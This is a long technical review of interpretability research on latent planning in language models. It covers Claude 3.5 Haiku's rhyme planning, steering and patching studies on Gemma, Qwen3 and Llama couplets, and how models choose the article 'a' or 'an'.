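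Later work supports the view that the training objective causes the failure. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to optimisation under next-token prediction, since a transformer can learn the solution under a modified objective. But adding more future tokens as targets is not always enough. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models that predicted several tokens at once failed on a five-path graph, while a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved it perfectly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a model trained to predict its own next hidden state solved every star graph tested. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) left open whether standard training can ever teach a language model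 this task.

It is harder to say how much this matters for ordinary language. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same problem could lead models to write stories with arbitrary twists and contrived resolutions. They also list exceptions, including short paths and cases where earlier training has taught the necessary operations. "An accountant" seems closer to these exceptions than to a star graph. A model learns from many other sentences that people who handle financial records are accountants, so it only has to apply that knowledge one word earlier.

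### Whether reinforcement learning adds pressure to plan

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may help explain why planning several tokens ahead was rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model they studied. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, and the model can go on to predict "accountant" as though it had planned correctly. They conjecture that models that have to continue from their own poor choices may face more pressure to plan. Models do this in on-policy reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. On a star graph, a model that wrote the wrong first step would follow the wrong path and miss the reward for reaching the goal.

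More pressure to plan doesn't necessarily make planning easier to learn. A model that has already learned the copying rule will reach the goal whenever its first step is right, so the reward depends only on whether that step was right. Bachmann and Nagarajan gave GPT-2 Large more information than such a reward provides by training it on the correct first step alone, and it still scored only 19% on five-path graphs. Reinforcement learning would therefore probably do more to strengthen planning that a model can already do than to teach it to plan.

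Training may also lead the model to do the work in its visible text. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a task in which the model is given two separate chains of nodes and a starting node, and has to name the last node in the starting node's chain. The reward depends only on the final token. The model can't produce the answer in a single step, but it can follow the chain one node at a time in its output, and the paper proves that training teaches it to do so if the data are suitable. Training should push a model more strongly to plan internally when it has to make an important choice before it can write out the work.

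No published experiment appears to have tested Hanna and Ameisen's conjecture directly. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in theory, but it addresses how well models solve planning problems, which need not involve a hidden plan. A direct test would use patching or steering on the same model before and after reinforcement learning, to see whether early representations had gained influence over later words and the words leading up to them. It would also need a comparison model given the same amount of additional supervised training, since any further training might improve planning.

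## How Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 as its lightweight commercial model. Its rhymes show in unusual detail how a planned word arises and affects the rest of a line, although a finished model can't show which stage of training leads to planning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

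Important parts of the computation that produced "rabbit" took place at the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected improvisation, with features for the rhyme and the meaning combining to favour "rabbit" just before the last word.

### A transcoder that spans layers

An ordinary transcoder replaces the MLP in a single layer. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues define it as

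feature activations at layer ℓ = JumpReLU( Wℓ × residual stream at layer ℓ )

predicted MLP output at layer ℓ = Σ V(k→ℓ) × feature activations at layer k, summed over all k ≤ ℓ

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The matrices Wℓ and V(k→ℓ) are learned by minimising the squared error of the predictions plus a penalty on active features. The penalty levels off as a feature becomes more active, so it mainly discourages using many features at once.

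Cross-layer features make the graph simpler. With ordinary transcoders, a concept that matters in ten successive layers may need a feature in each of them, whereas one cross-layer feature can replace all ten. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which typically about a hundred are active at any one token. The graph for a short prompt can still have millions of edges, so a pruning step removes the nodes and edges that influence the output least. By default, this cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. The researchers then group the remaining features by hand, so a published diagram has only a few labelled boxes.

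As in other attribution graphs, error nodes stand for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. They have no incoming edges, so a path traced backward stops at them. The graph also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can't show why the model attended to the newline.

Because the graph describes a substitute for the model, Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. To suppress a feature, they set its activation to a negative multiple of the normal value, typically −10 times. To inject one, they raised its activation to several times its normal maximum. They chose the feature labels and groups before measuring any effects, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

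Some of the agreement between the graph and the model is still automatic. The researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the effects on features before that layer have to match the graph's direct effects. They consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence, because these don't have to match the graph.

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The graph for the last word of the couplet has three main steps:

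1. Features active at "it" activate features for rhymes with the sounds "eet", "it" and "et".
2. The rhyme features activate features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit", at the newline.
3. These word features increase the activity of "say rabbit" features at the position just before the last word, which make the model more likely to output "rabbit".

The full graph also contains features for earlier sounds in the possible words, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab". The model therefore represented more of the rhyme than its last syllable.

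The "rabbit" features at the newline appear to be the same ones that are active when the model reads about rabbits. So finding one in a hidden state doesn't by itself show whether the model is planning to write "rabbit" or has just read it. Telling these apart requires knowing where the feature is active and what it affects.

A feature's name can also mislead readers about its effect. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in a late layer that is typically active just before "rabbit" but makes that token less likely and the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they are not sure.

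### Changing the planned word

The researchers changed the features at the newline in two kinds of test. In one, they kept the text up to "His hunger was like a starving" and looked at how the model finished the line. In the other, they had the model rewrite the whole second line and estimated the probability of each last word from 500 samples per condition.

| Change at the newline | Endings after "His hunger was like a starving" | Last words when the model rewrote the whole line |
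|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6%, bandit 3% | it 30%, several others at 1% |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21%, lamb 5% | blabber 5%, grabber 4%, bar 3% |
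| Suppress the "it" rhyme and inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5% |

The test with a fixed beginning is good evidence of forward planning. The visible text was the same in every condition, so any difference in the ending must come from the change to the hidden states at the newline. Suppressing "rabbit" raised "habit" from 19% to 95%, even though "like a starving habit" makes little sense. The features at the newline thus outweighed the meaning of the words just before the ending.

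When the researchers removed the "it" rhyme, the model still usually named an animal that could be starving, including "jaguar" and "cobra", which don't rhyme with "grab it". When they injected the "ee" rhyme, it chose animals with that sound. Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore seems to represent sound and meaning separately enough that the researchers could change the sound and largely keep the meaning.

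When the model rewrote the whole line with "rabbit" suppressed, the share of lines ending in "habit" fell from 34% to 26%, while the share ending in "it", as in "nabbed it", rose from 34% to 44%. The usual summary, that suppressing "rabbit" produces a line ending in "habit", holds when the line already begins "His hunger was", but not for the second line in general.

The unaltered model ended only 22% of its sampled lines with "rabbit". At the newline, the model therefore holds several candidates, and the words it writes next help determine which one it uses. This is weaker than a latent commitment, in which the outcome is largely fixed before the model writes it. Lindsey and colleagues also describe the model as holding several possible words at once. When they suppressed "rabbit", the "habit" features stayed at 98% of their normal level, so the two candidates were largely independent at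 that point.

One of the sampled lines suggests that these features mainly influence the last word of the line. With "rabbit" suppressed at the newline, the model wrote "The rabbit knew he really craved it", using "rabbit" as the subject even though the suppression had almost eliminated it as a last word.

### Why the newline matters

Lindsey and colleagues then repeated the "green" intervention at one token after another. Each time, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features, injected "green", and measured the probability that the line would end in "green". The intervention worked only at the newline.

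The result fits a mechanism in which the model looks up candidate rhymes at the newline when it needs them. If the "green" feature simply made the word more likely wherever it was active, injecting it closer to the end of the line should have worked at least as well. In the terms used for other networks, the newline is the planning site for this couplet. However, the test covers only one poem, and because the attention patterns were held fixed, it doesn't explain how the lookup works.

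The newline may be a convenient place to store such information because it carries little meaning of its own. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Haiku often stores important information at punctuation and line breaks. For example, features for harmful requests are often active at the newlines between a user's message and the model's reply. Other researchers have found information about a text's sentiment stored at commas.

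### How the last word affects the words before it

These results mostly concern the last word of the line. To find out whether the planned word also influences the words before it, Lindsey and colleagues drew a second graph, for the word "like". The "rabbit" features at the newline appeared in this graph too. They activated features for comparisons, which are normally active before phrases such as "like a", and these raised the probability of "like". The graph also included features for approaching the end of a rhyming line.

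The researchers then suppressed "rabbit" and let the model continue from "His hunger was". Instead of "like a starving rabbit", it wrote "a powerful habit". The comparison features became inactive, while the "habit" features remained active.

This is the study's best evidence of backward planning. When the words "like a starving" were already fixed, the same suppression produced the awkward "starving habit", but when the model could choose those words itself, it wrote a phrase that suited "habit". The representation at the newline affected both the last word and the words leading up to it, so it met both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning.

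The graph alone would be weaker evidence because it explains the word "like", and "like a" can precede almost any noun, so it does little to prepare for "rabbit". "Starving" is more specific to an animal, but the graph doesn't explain that word. The intervention adds stronger evidence because it changed the whole phrase to one that made sense with the new ending.

The "green" results support the same conclusion. After "like a starving", the three most likely endings with "green" had a combined probability of 41%, and two of them inserted an extra noun, as in "gremlin green". When the model could write the entire line, it ended in "green" 73% of the time, as in "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green", even though the researchers injected the feature at only a third of the strength. A plausible explanation is that the model reaches the planned word more easily when it can build a suitable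 sentence around it.

Lindsey and colleagues report a similar backward influence in a maths problem, where the model worked towards an answer that the user had suggested.

### Other poems

The researchers also tested the interventions on a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. It had originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, the second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

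The 70% figure measures how often the model follows a plan that researchers have inserted, not how often it makes one. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, so how often the model plans remains unclear.

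The 70% figure also counts only last words, so it measures forward planning. The sample lines suggest that the model often prepared for the new ending too. "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green" reads naturally, and another line about books ends with pages that "hop and bounce like a rabbit". But a few successful samples can't show how often this happened. The regeneration test that Maar and colleagues later used, in which a model fills in the missing last word from the rest of the line, would measure that better.

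One of the samples listed as a success ends in "a timid hare" after the researchers injected "rabbit". Either the scoring accepted closely related words or the researchers included this line to illustrate a partial success. The ending suggests that the "rabbit" feature may represent something broader than the word itself, in which case the model planned an idea and chose the wording later.

Neither "green" nor "rabbit" rhymes with "light", so the injected word overrode the rhyme the model would normally have kept. That shows how much influence the newline has, but the effect may be partly due to the strength of the intervention. In the carrot couplet, the researchers injected "green" at 5 to 15 times its normal maximum, and changes this large may put the model in an unnatural state. The suppressions may do the same, since −10 times the normal activation is far outside the usual range and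 isn't the same as removing a feature. The model still wrote fluent, sensible lines, which makes it less likely that the interventions merely disrupted it but doesn't rule out unusual internal behaviour.

### What the graphs may leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes and call them a biased sample. Even in a successful case, a graph captures only a small part of what the model computes. The couplet therefore shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not how often it plans in ordinary writing.

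Selecting which examples to report weakens claims about how often the model plans more than claims about this couplet. The researchers had expected a different mechanism, and the model's outputs changed as the graph predicted. If the model only improvised the last word at the end of the line, the effects of changing the newline features would be hard to explain.

The individual steps in the graph are less certain. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the method on a small artificial network that computes logical functions in known steps. The transcoder could replace several successive steps with a sum of one-step computations, so that its output still matched the network's but no longer showed how the network had reached it. The paper finds that common penalties on active features can encourage this error. A cross-layer feature can write directly to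 many later layers, so skipping an intermediate step may reduce the number of features needed. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes suggest very different explanations of the same behaviour.

The couplet's graph could therefore be missing steps between the rhyme features and "rabbit", or between "rabbit" and the comparison features. The evidence that the newline affects the last word is more secure because it comes from interventions in Claude itself. But those interventions are not completely independent of the transcoder, because its features are used to decide what to change.

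### Newer Claude models

Later research by Anthropic used other methods to find planned rhymes in newer models. In an example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the line "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The Jacobian lens, which identifies words that a hidden state tends to make a model produce, already showed "fight" at the start of the second line.

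The researchers then exchanged "fight" for "light". They measured how strongly each hidden state pointed in each word's direction, swapped the two values and left the rest of the state unchanged. The model wrote "morning" instead of "coming", and the line ended in "morning light". This is evidence of backward planning as well as forward planning, because "morning" comes before "light" and suits it better than "coming" does.

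The swap's result is less likely than those of the earlier interventions to come from an extreme hidden state, because the size of the change depends on values already present in the model. However, the researchers made the swap at every token position, so the experiment doesn't show that the newline was the planning site. The word that changed was also immediately before the planned one, whereas "like" came three words before "rabbit", so the result is consistent with planning over a shorter distance than in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The experiment also covers only one couplet, and the paper's larger tests of the same intervention use factual questions that take two steps to answer.

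*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that turns a hidden state into a written description. In Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, these descriptions indicate that Claude Opus 4.6 was also planning to end a couplet with "rabbit" before it reached the end.

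Without an intervention, such a description doesn't show that the plan affected the output. Anthropic had also published the carrot couplet in March 2025, so a later model's training data may have included "rabbit" as the answer to a similar prompt. The Sonnet 4.5 result is stronger evidence because it uses a different rhyme and includes an intervention.

These studies make it less likely that the original finding was an artefact of the cross-layer transcoder or a peculiarity of one model. But all of them come from Anthropic, which has not released the weights of its Claude models. Without the weights, outside researchers can't examine or change Claude's hidden states, so they have looked for rhyme planning in open models.

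## Rhyme planning in open-weight models, and why the studies disagree

Four studies have tested open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on couplets and reached different conclusions. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as a billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen find that Qwen3 models often identify a rhyme in advance but seldom prepare the line for it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, report that only one of the 14 models they tested relies on rhyme information at the newline, where Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Nainani and colleagues find no planning when Gemma 2 2B completes the carrot couplet.

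The measurements conflict less than these conclusions suggest. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers changed different hidden states and used different criteria for calling a result planning.

### Steering the rhyme from the end of the first line

The broadest study, by Maar and colleagues, covers 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words in "-ing" or "-ight", and used Claude to write 105 opening lines for each. They used 85 lines per rhyme family to build the steering vectors and the other 20 for testing. For each of 20 pairs of rhyme families, they added the vector at a single token and had the model write 50 second lines for every test line, which gave 1,000 couplets per pair.

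With steering, most models ended on the target rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed with the first line. The steered rate was much lower only for the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were among the worst at rhyming without steering. Larger models generally rhymed more reliably than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models more reliably than their base versions. The researchers used the layer and position at which each vector worked best, which probably raises the steered rates slightly. But if no setting had a real effect, choosing the best one could hardly make a model rhyme on "-ight" after a line ending in "wing" as often as it normally rhymes.

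Hanna and Ameisen found something similar by changing features instead of adding an average difference. They took 985 opening lines that Qwen3 32B had written on 43 topics. Without intervention, Qwen3 14B followed them with a rhyming line about 60% of the time. They then multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and added the rhyme features of another couplet at seven times their original strength. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. The rule for finding rhyme features missed many, so these figures may understate the effect.

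Both studies describe this as forward planning. They agree that, in models from several developers, a change at the end of the first line can determine the rhyme several words later.

### A plan, or only a cue

That result has a simpler explanation that doesn't involve planning. A model could write "Soaring above where true joy will" and only then attend back to "wing" to find a rhyme. If researchers have made the hidden state at "wing" resemble that of an "-ight" word, this model will also end its line on "-ight". The new ending therefore shows that the model uses that hidden state, but not that it had chosen a rhyme by the end of the first line.

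The state at the last word may therefore be a cue that the model uses when it writes later tokens, and any model that rhymes needs such a cue. The same caution applies to reasoning. If changing part of a question changes the final answer, the answer depends on that part, but the model may have chosen the answer at any point before writing it.

The concern is more serious because, as Maar and colleagues found, steering at the last word typically worked in the lower layers, where a hidden state still mostly reflects the word itself. In an example from the lowest layer, Ma and Rui ran a model on "She wandered home alone into the dark" and replaced the hidden state at "dark" with the one from the same sentence ending in "night". The model finished the couplet with "a strange and eerie light". At that layer, the intervention is little different from typing "night" into the prompt.

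The newline after the first line is a better place to look for a plan. It has no sound, so any rhyme information there must come from the words before it. When Maar and colleagues steered at the newline, the effect was pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. The effect was slightly weaker than at the last word. The researchers suggest that some information still reached the second line directly from the last word, which they had left unchanged.

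They also found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that is active at words that rhyme with "night" and at the newline after the first line of a couplet. It isn't active at the newline after the second line, when there is no rhyme left to find. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active at the rhyming words but not specifically at the newline after them, which fits the failure of newline steering in that model.

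### Rhyme information that most models don't use

Steering at the newline can fail either because there is no rhyme information at that position or because the model doesn't use it. Ma and Rui separated these possibilities with probes and activation patching. They tested six sizes of Qwen3, four of Gemma 3 and four of Llama 3, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

For the probes, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines and had each model write its own. They then trained a linear probe on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the last word of the new line from a single hidden state, and tested it on the other 200. The last word came on average eight tokens after the newline.

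As a control, they had the models continue 1,200 passages of ordinary text from the Pile and trained probes to predict tokens at increasing distances. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that uses only how common each word is. In couplets, the newline probes did far better than that baseline, so their success doesn't come from a general ability to predict text eight tokens ahead.

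However, the control can't show that the newline state holds the chosen word, because a state containing only the sound of "fright" would also help a probe predict "night". Similarly, Ma and Rui note that the newline may attend strongly to the rhyming word and so pick up its information without any later computation using it.

They compared probe accuracy at the newline with accuracy at the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, the largest difference at any layer rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the 95% intervals included zero for every model up to 8 billion parameters, but the difference was clearly positive in the largest model of each family. Large models in all three families therefore concentrate rhyme information at the newline.

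The patching experiment used five pairs of prompts that differ in one word. In one pair, the first prompt has "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the second has "She felt a sudden sense of fear", and both continue with "and hoped that". The researchers ran the model on the first prompt, replaced one hidden state with its counterpart from the second, and counted how often the line then rhymed with "fear". They took 20 samples for each pair. The words in most pairs are close in meaning, such as "grief" and "pain", so the patch changed the rhyme without changing the subject much.

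In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word worked well in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the newline became effective at about the same depth and peaked at a rate of 0.63 at layer 33 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78). Ma and Rui call this a handoff. By about layer 30, the newline position already holds the relevant information from the last word, and later tokens mostly use the newline instead, so changing the last word in higher layers has little effect.

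No other model behaved this way. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the last word worked at every layer, and patching the newline had almost no effect. The researchers also replaced the states at all layers at once, in case the information was spread across several of them. Doing this at the newline produced the new rhyme in 67% of samples from Gemma 3 27B and in 0% to 7% from each of the other 13 models. Doing it at the last word produced the new rhyme in 42% to 90% of samples from every model with at least 3 billion parameters.

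Five prompt pairs are a small sample, and the rate at layer 33 ranged from 0.40 to 0.90 across pairs. A steering test with ten rhyme families and more prompts gave similar results, which strengthens the finding. Newline steering succeeded 85% to 95% of the time between layers 30 and 40 in Gemma 3 27B, but had no detectable effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B.

### Five heads that carry the rhyme

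Ma and Rui traced the handoff to particular attention heads. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 of Gemma 3 27B by how strongly they attend from the newline to the last word. Three heads gave the last word at least 95% of their attention. Patching one head at a time had no measurable effect, and patching the top three had almost none, but patching the top five produced the new rhyme in 46% of samples.

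That intervention copies everything the five heads produced in the other run, including anything they read from other words. A stricter version isolates the route from the last word to the newline:

1. Run the original prompt with only the hidden state at the last word replaced, and save what the five heads then write at the newline.
2. Run the original prompt again without that replacement, and insert only the saved outputs at the newline.

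Patching five attention heads produced the new rhyme in 57% of samples, which is 90% of the 63% rate from replacing the whole newline state at its best layer. Patching 15 heads lowered the rate to 32%. The researchers tried several numbers of heads on the same five prompt pairs and got the best result with five heads, so the 90% is probably somewhat high. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did patching the MLPs at the newline.

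The result shows how rhyme information reaches the newline, but that information may be only a cue. The simplest explanation is that the five heads copy the sound of "fear" a couple of tokens forward. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, Lindsey and colleagues found features at the newline for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit".

In a small experiment reported in an appendix, Maar and colleagues steered the two Gemma models at the newline between "night" and "light" as the last word of a couplet. Because these words rhyme, a vector that changed only the sound could not favour one of them. Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. This effect was weaker than that of steering between rhyme families.

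The newline in Gemma 3 27B therefore seems to carry information about the word as well as its sound. But the test used a single opening line, and the researchers built the vector from a handful of lines that strongly suggested one word or the other. The vector may have represented a theme, such as darkness, instead of a choice of word.

The newline isn't essential either. Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma 3 27B's attention to the last word, the newline, or both while it completed couplets, and it rhymed poorly only when they blocked both. Patching shows that the model normally relies on the newline in its later layers, but the last word can apparently take over if the newline is unavailable. The handoff alone could have suggested that the newline was the only source of the rhyme.

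Scale alone doesn't explain which models use the newline, since Gemma 2 9B does and Llama 3.1 70B does not. Ma and Rui found that Gemma 3 27B was unique among the models they studied, but they didn't test Gemma 2 9B, so their finding doesn't contradict the earlier result. They leave open whether the difference comes from the architecture or the training.

### When the second line takes up the rhyme

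Wherever a model stores the rhyme, it matters when the model starts using it to write the second line. A model that uses the rhyme only to choose the last word is improvising. The earlier it starts, the more words it can choose to suit the ending.

Maar and colleagues examined this in Gemma 2 9B by steering the model at the newline and looking for places in the second line where its predictions changed sharply. After the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the model wrote "And stood for years, enduring" and was about to continue with "every trick". Steering towards "-ain" made "sun and rain" the more likely continuation.

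They then removed the steering and copied in only the outputs of two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31. To measure the effect, they compared the logits of the first tokens of the two continuations:

| Condition | Logit for the steered continuation minus logit for the original one |
|---|---|
| No steering | −2.60 |
| Outputs of the two heads only | 4.61 |
| Full steering | 5.48 |

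The two heads therefore recovered 89% of the steering effect in this couplet, and 59%, 66% and 93% in the other three analysed. MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turned the copied information into specific predictions.

Throughout the second line, these heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline. They strongly affect the next token only at certain positions, usually towards the end. In three of the four couplets, the two continuations diverge within the last few words, as with "in vain" and "quite sick". In the fourth, which has the line about a bird's wing, they diverge right after "Soaring above".

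Hanna and Ameisen found a similar circuit in the larger Qwen3 models. They drew attribution graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model. In one, Qwen3 14B follows "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". There is little sign of the rhyme when the model begins the second line. About halfway through, features for approaching the end of a line of poetry activate and make the model attend to the end of the first line. Features for the sound "-ayed" there activate similar features in the second line, which eventually produce "laid".

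The researchers tested each part of this account by suppressing or amplifying the features. They had selected only couplets that rhymed, so the rhyming rate started at 100%. Suppressing the features for approaching the end of a line reduced it to below 20% in all but the smallest model. Suppressing the features that mark the end of the first line had a similar effect. Amplifying the approaching-end features near the start of the second line made the model rhyme more than two tokens early, and sometimes it kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

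Both studies describe attention heads that fetch the rhyme from the end of the first line and affect the wording mostly in the later part of the second line. Maar and colleagues describe this as carrying out a plan, while Hanna and Ameisen describe it as looking back and see little planning in it. Whether the words the model writes after fetching the rhyme lead towards it matters more than what the process is called.

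### Whether the words in between lead to the rhyme

Maar and colleagues ran their regeneration test, in which a model fills in the last word without seeing the first line, on all 23 models. Every model chose a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often the other rhyme families turned up. Steered lines led to their new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to theirs. This is the main evidence for calling planning universal, although the researchers add that it is weaker in small models.

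Hanna and Ameisen first checked whether steering changed the words in between. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered line diverged from the original earlier than a line sampled at random from the unsteered model did. In the two smallest models, steering made no more difference than random sampling.

They then tested whether the new words suited the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the original and steered second lines, then had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered wording prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after that wording, but it did so about equally often after both. Given the steered wording without steering, the model returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. They conclude that strong backward planning is absent, although the results for the 8B and 14B models slightly support it.

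The two tests can give opposite results for the same line. Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on, which gave the model a strong signal for the new rhyme. The model may therefore have relied little on the words in between, and a modest contribution from them would be hard to detect. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which left those words as the only source of information about the rhyme, so even a modest contribution is detectable.

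The regeneration test has the opposite weakness, because a line can pass it without much planning. If the model takes the rhyme into account just before the end and writes "sun and", almost any reader would complete the phrase with "rain", so the line passes even though the model may have prepared only two words. A shared theme can also help a line pass. A line that follows one about a bird's wing is likely to be about birds, which makes "sing" a natural ending whether or not the model planned it.

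Steering partly controls for this, since the first line and its theme stay the same while the rhyme changes. But a vector built from lines ending in "-ight" words may carry some of the meaning of "light" and "night" along with their sound, and so lead the model to write about light.

Hanna and Ameisen also found some planning a few words ahead. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for one particular word was active before the model reached it, such as a "night" feature ahead of "in the night". They used such features from the couplet graphs to steer the models on fragments of children's stories. Steering changed "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". Even in the best case, only about 10% of outputs contained the intended word, made sense and had wording that prepared for it.

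Both studies therefore support backward planning over short phrases. There is less evidence that open models shape most of a line around its last word, and it consists largely of individual examples, such as the line that changes after "Soaring above". Ma and Rui's patching experiment doesn't test this, because every prompt included the first three words of the second line and the researchers scored only the rhyme.

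### Planning a sound without planning a word

Nainani and colleagues set the strictest condition on what a model must represent to count as planning. They gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B the carrot couplet, and it continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Under their definition, this continuation would show planning only if an early feature promoted "habit" itself and suppressing that feature changed the rest of the line.

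No feature passed. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the final step. There, features for sounds such as "et" combined with features for compulsion, which respond to phrases such as "had to grab" and "must". Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The line fits that account, since "crunchy" suits a carrot but doesn't prepare for "habit".

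The negative result covers only one prompt, and the test looks only for features that point to a specific later word. If Gemma 2 2B had chosen an "-it" rhyme at the end of the first line but not yet the word "habit", the test could easily have missed it. The features also came from sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained only on MLP outputs from the base model, so they may have missed information that attention carried.

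Maar and colleagues count planning a rhyme sound as planning, so a 2B model could pass their test and fail this one. In their experiments, steering easily changed the rhyme family, but even in Gemma 2 9B it had only a limited effect on the choice between "night" and "light". They suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models.

### Comparing the four verdicts

| Study | Models | Test for planning | Position changed | Verdict |
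|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models from four families, 1B to 32B | Steering changes the rhyme, and the rest of the line leads to it without the first line | Last word or newline, whichever works best | Planning is universal but weaker in small models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Steering changes the rhyme, and the steered wording suits the new rhyme better than the original wording | End of the first line | Forward planning in larger models, little backward planning |
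| Ma and Rui | 14 models from three families, 0.6B to 70B | Replacing a hidden state changes the rhyme | Last word and newline separately | Only Gemma 3 27B relies on the newline |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | An early feature promotes the exact last word, and suppressing it changes the line | Earlier positions where such a feature is active | Improvisation on the one couplet tested |

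The conclusion that planning is universal holds only if we accept that the last word of the first line can be a planning site and that a slight shift in wording is enough for backward planning. Ma and Rui also changed the rhyme in most of their models by patching that last word, but they interpret this as the model using the rhyming word as a cue. On that interpretation, much of the forward planning in the other two steering studies would also be just cue use.

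The choice of models adds to the disagreement. Qwen3 models are relatively poor at rhyming. In tests by Maar and colleagues, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B rhymed slightly better than the instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B. Their measures of planning also rose with rhyming ability. The weak backward planning that Hanna and Ameisen report may therefore be partly specific to Qwen3, and it would be risky to assume the same of Gemma 3 27B, which they didn't test.

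To separate a plan from a cue more directly, researchers could alter the rhyme information at the newline while the model writes the first half of the second line, then restore the original before it continues. If the first half led towards the inserted rhyme, the model must have used that information well before it needed a last word. If the first half showed no such tendency and the line ended on the original rhyme, the better explanation would be that the model looks back at the rhyme information only late in the line. None of the four studies reports such a test.

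## Articles, verbs and code chosen to fit a later word

Many different lines can lead to the same rhyme, so it is hard to tell whether the middle of a line prepares for its last word. Grammar restricts the choice of an earlier word more tightly. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write the article first, but "an" is right only if a word such as "accountant" follows. Hanna and Ameisen used sentences like this to study the shortest plan their definition allows, with one token between the hidden state and the planned word.

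### How Qwen3 14B arrives at "an"

The test set had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". Each prompt began with a complete example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", to show the model that an article and a noun should follow. The attribution graph for the accountant sentence in Qwen3 14B has four main stages, all at the word "is":

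1. The description activates features for accountants and accounting.
2. These activate features that promote the word "accountant" or its opening letters, "acc".
3. Those in turn activate features that promote "an".
4. The model outputs "an".

Like the "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the noun's features seem to represent the word in general rather than specifically a plan to write it.

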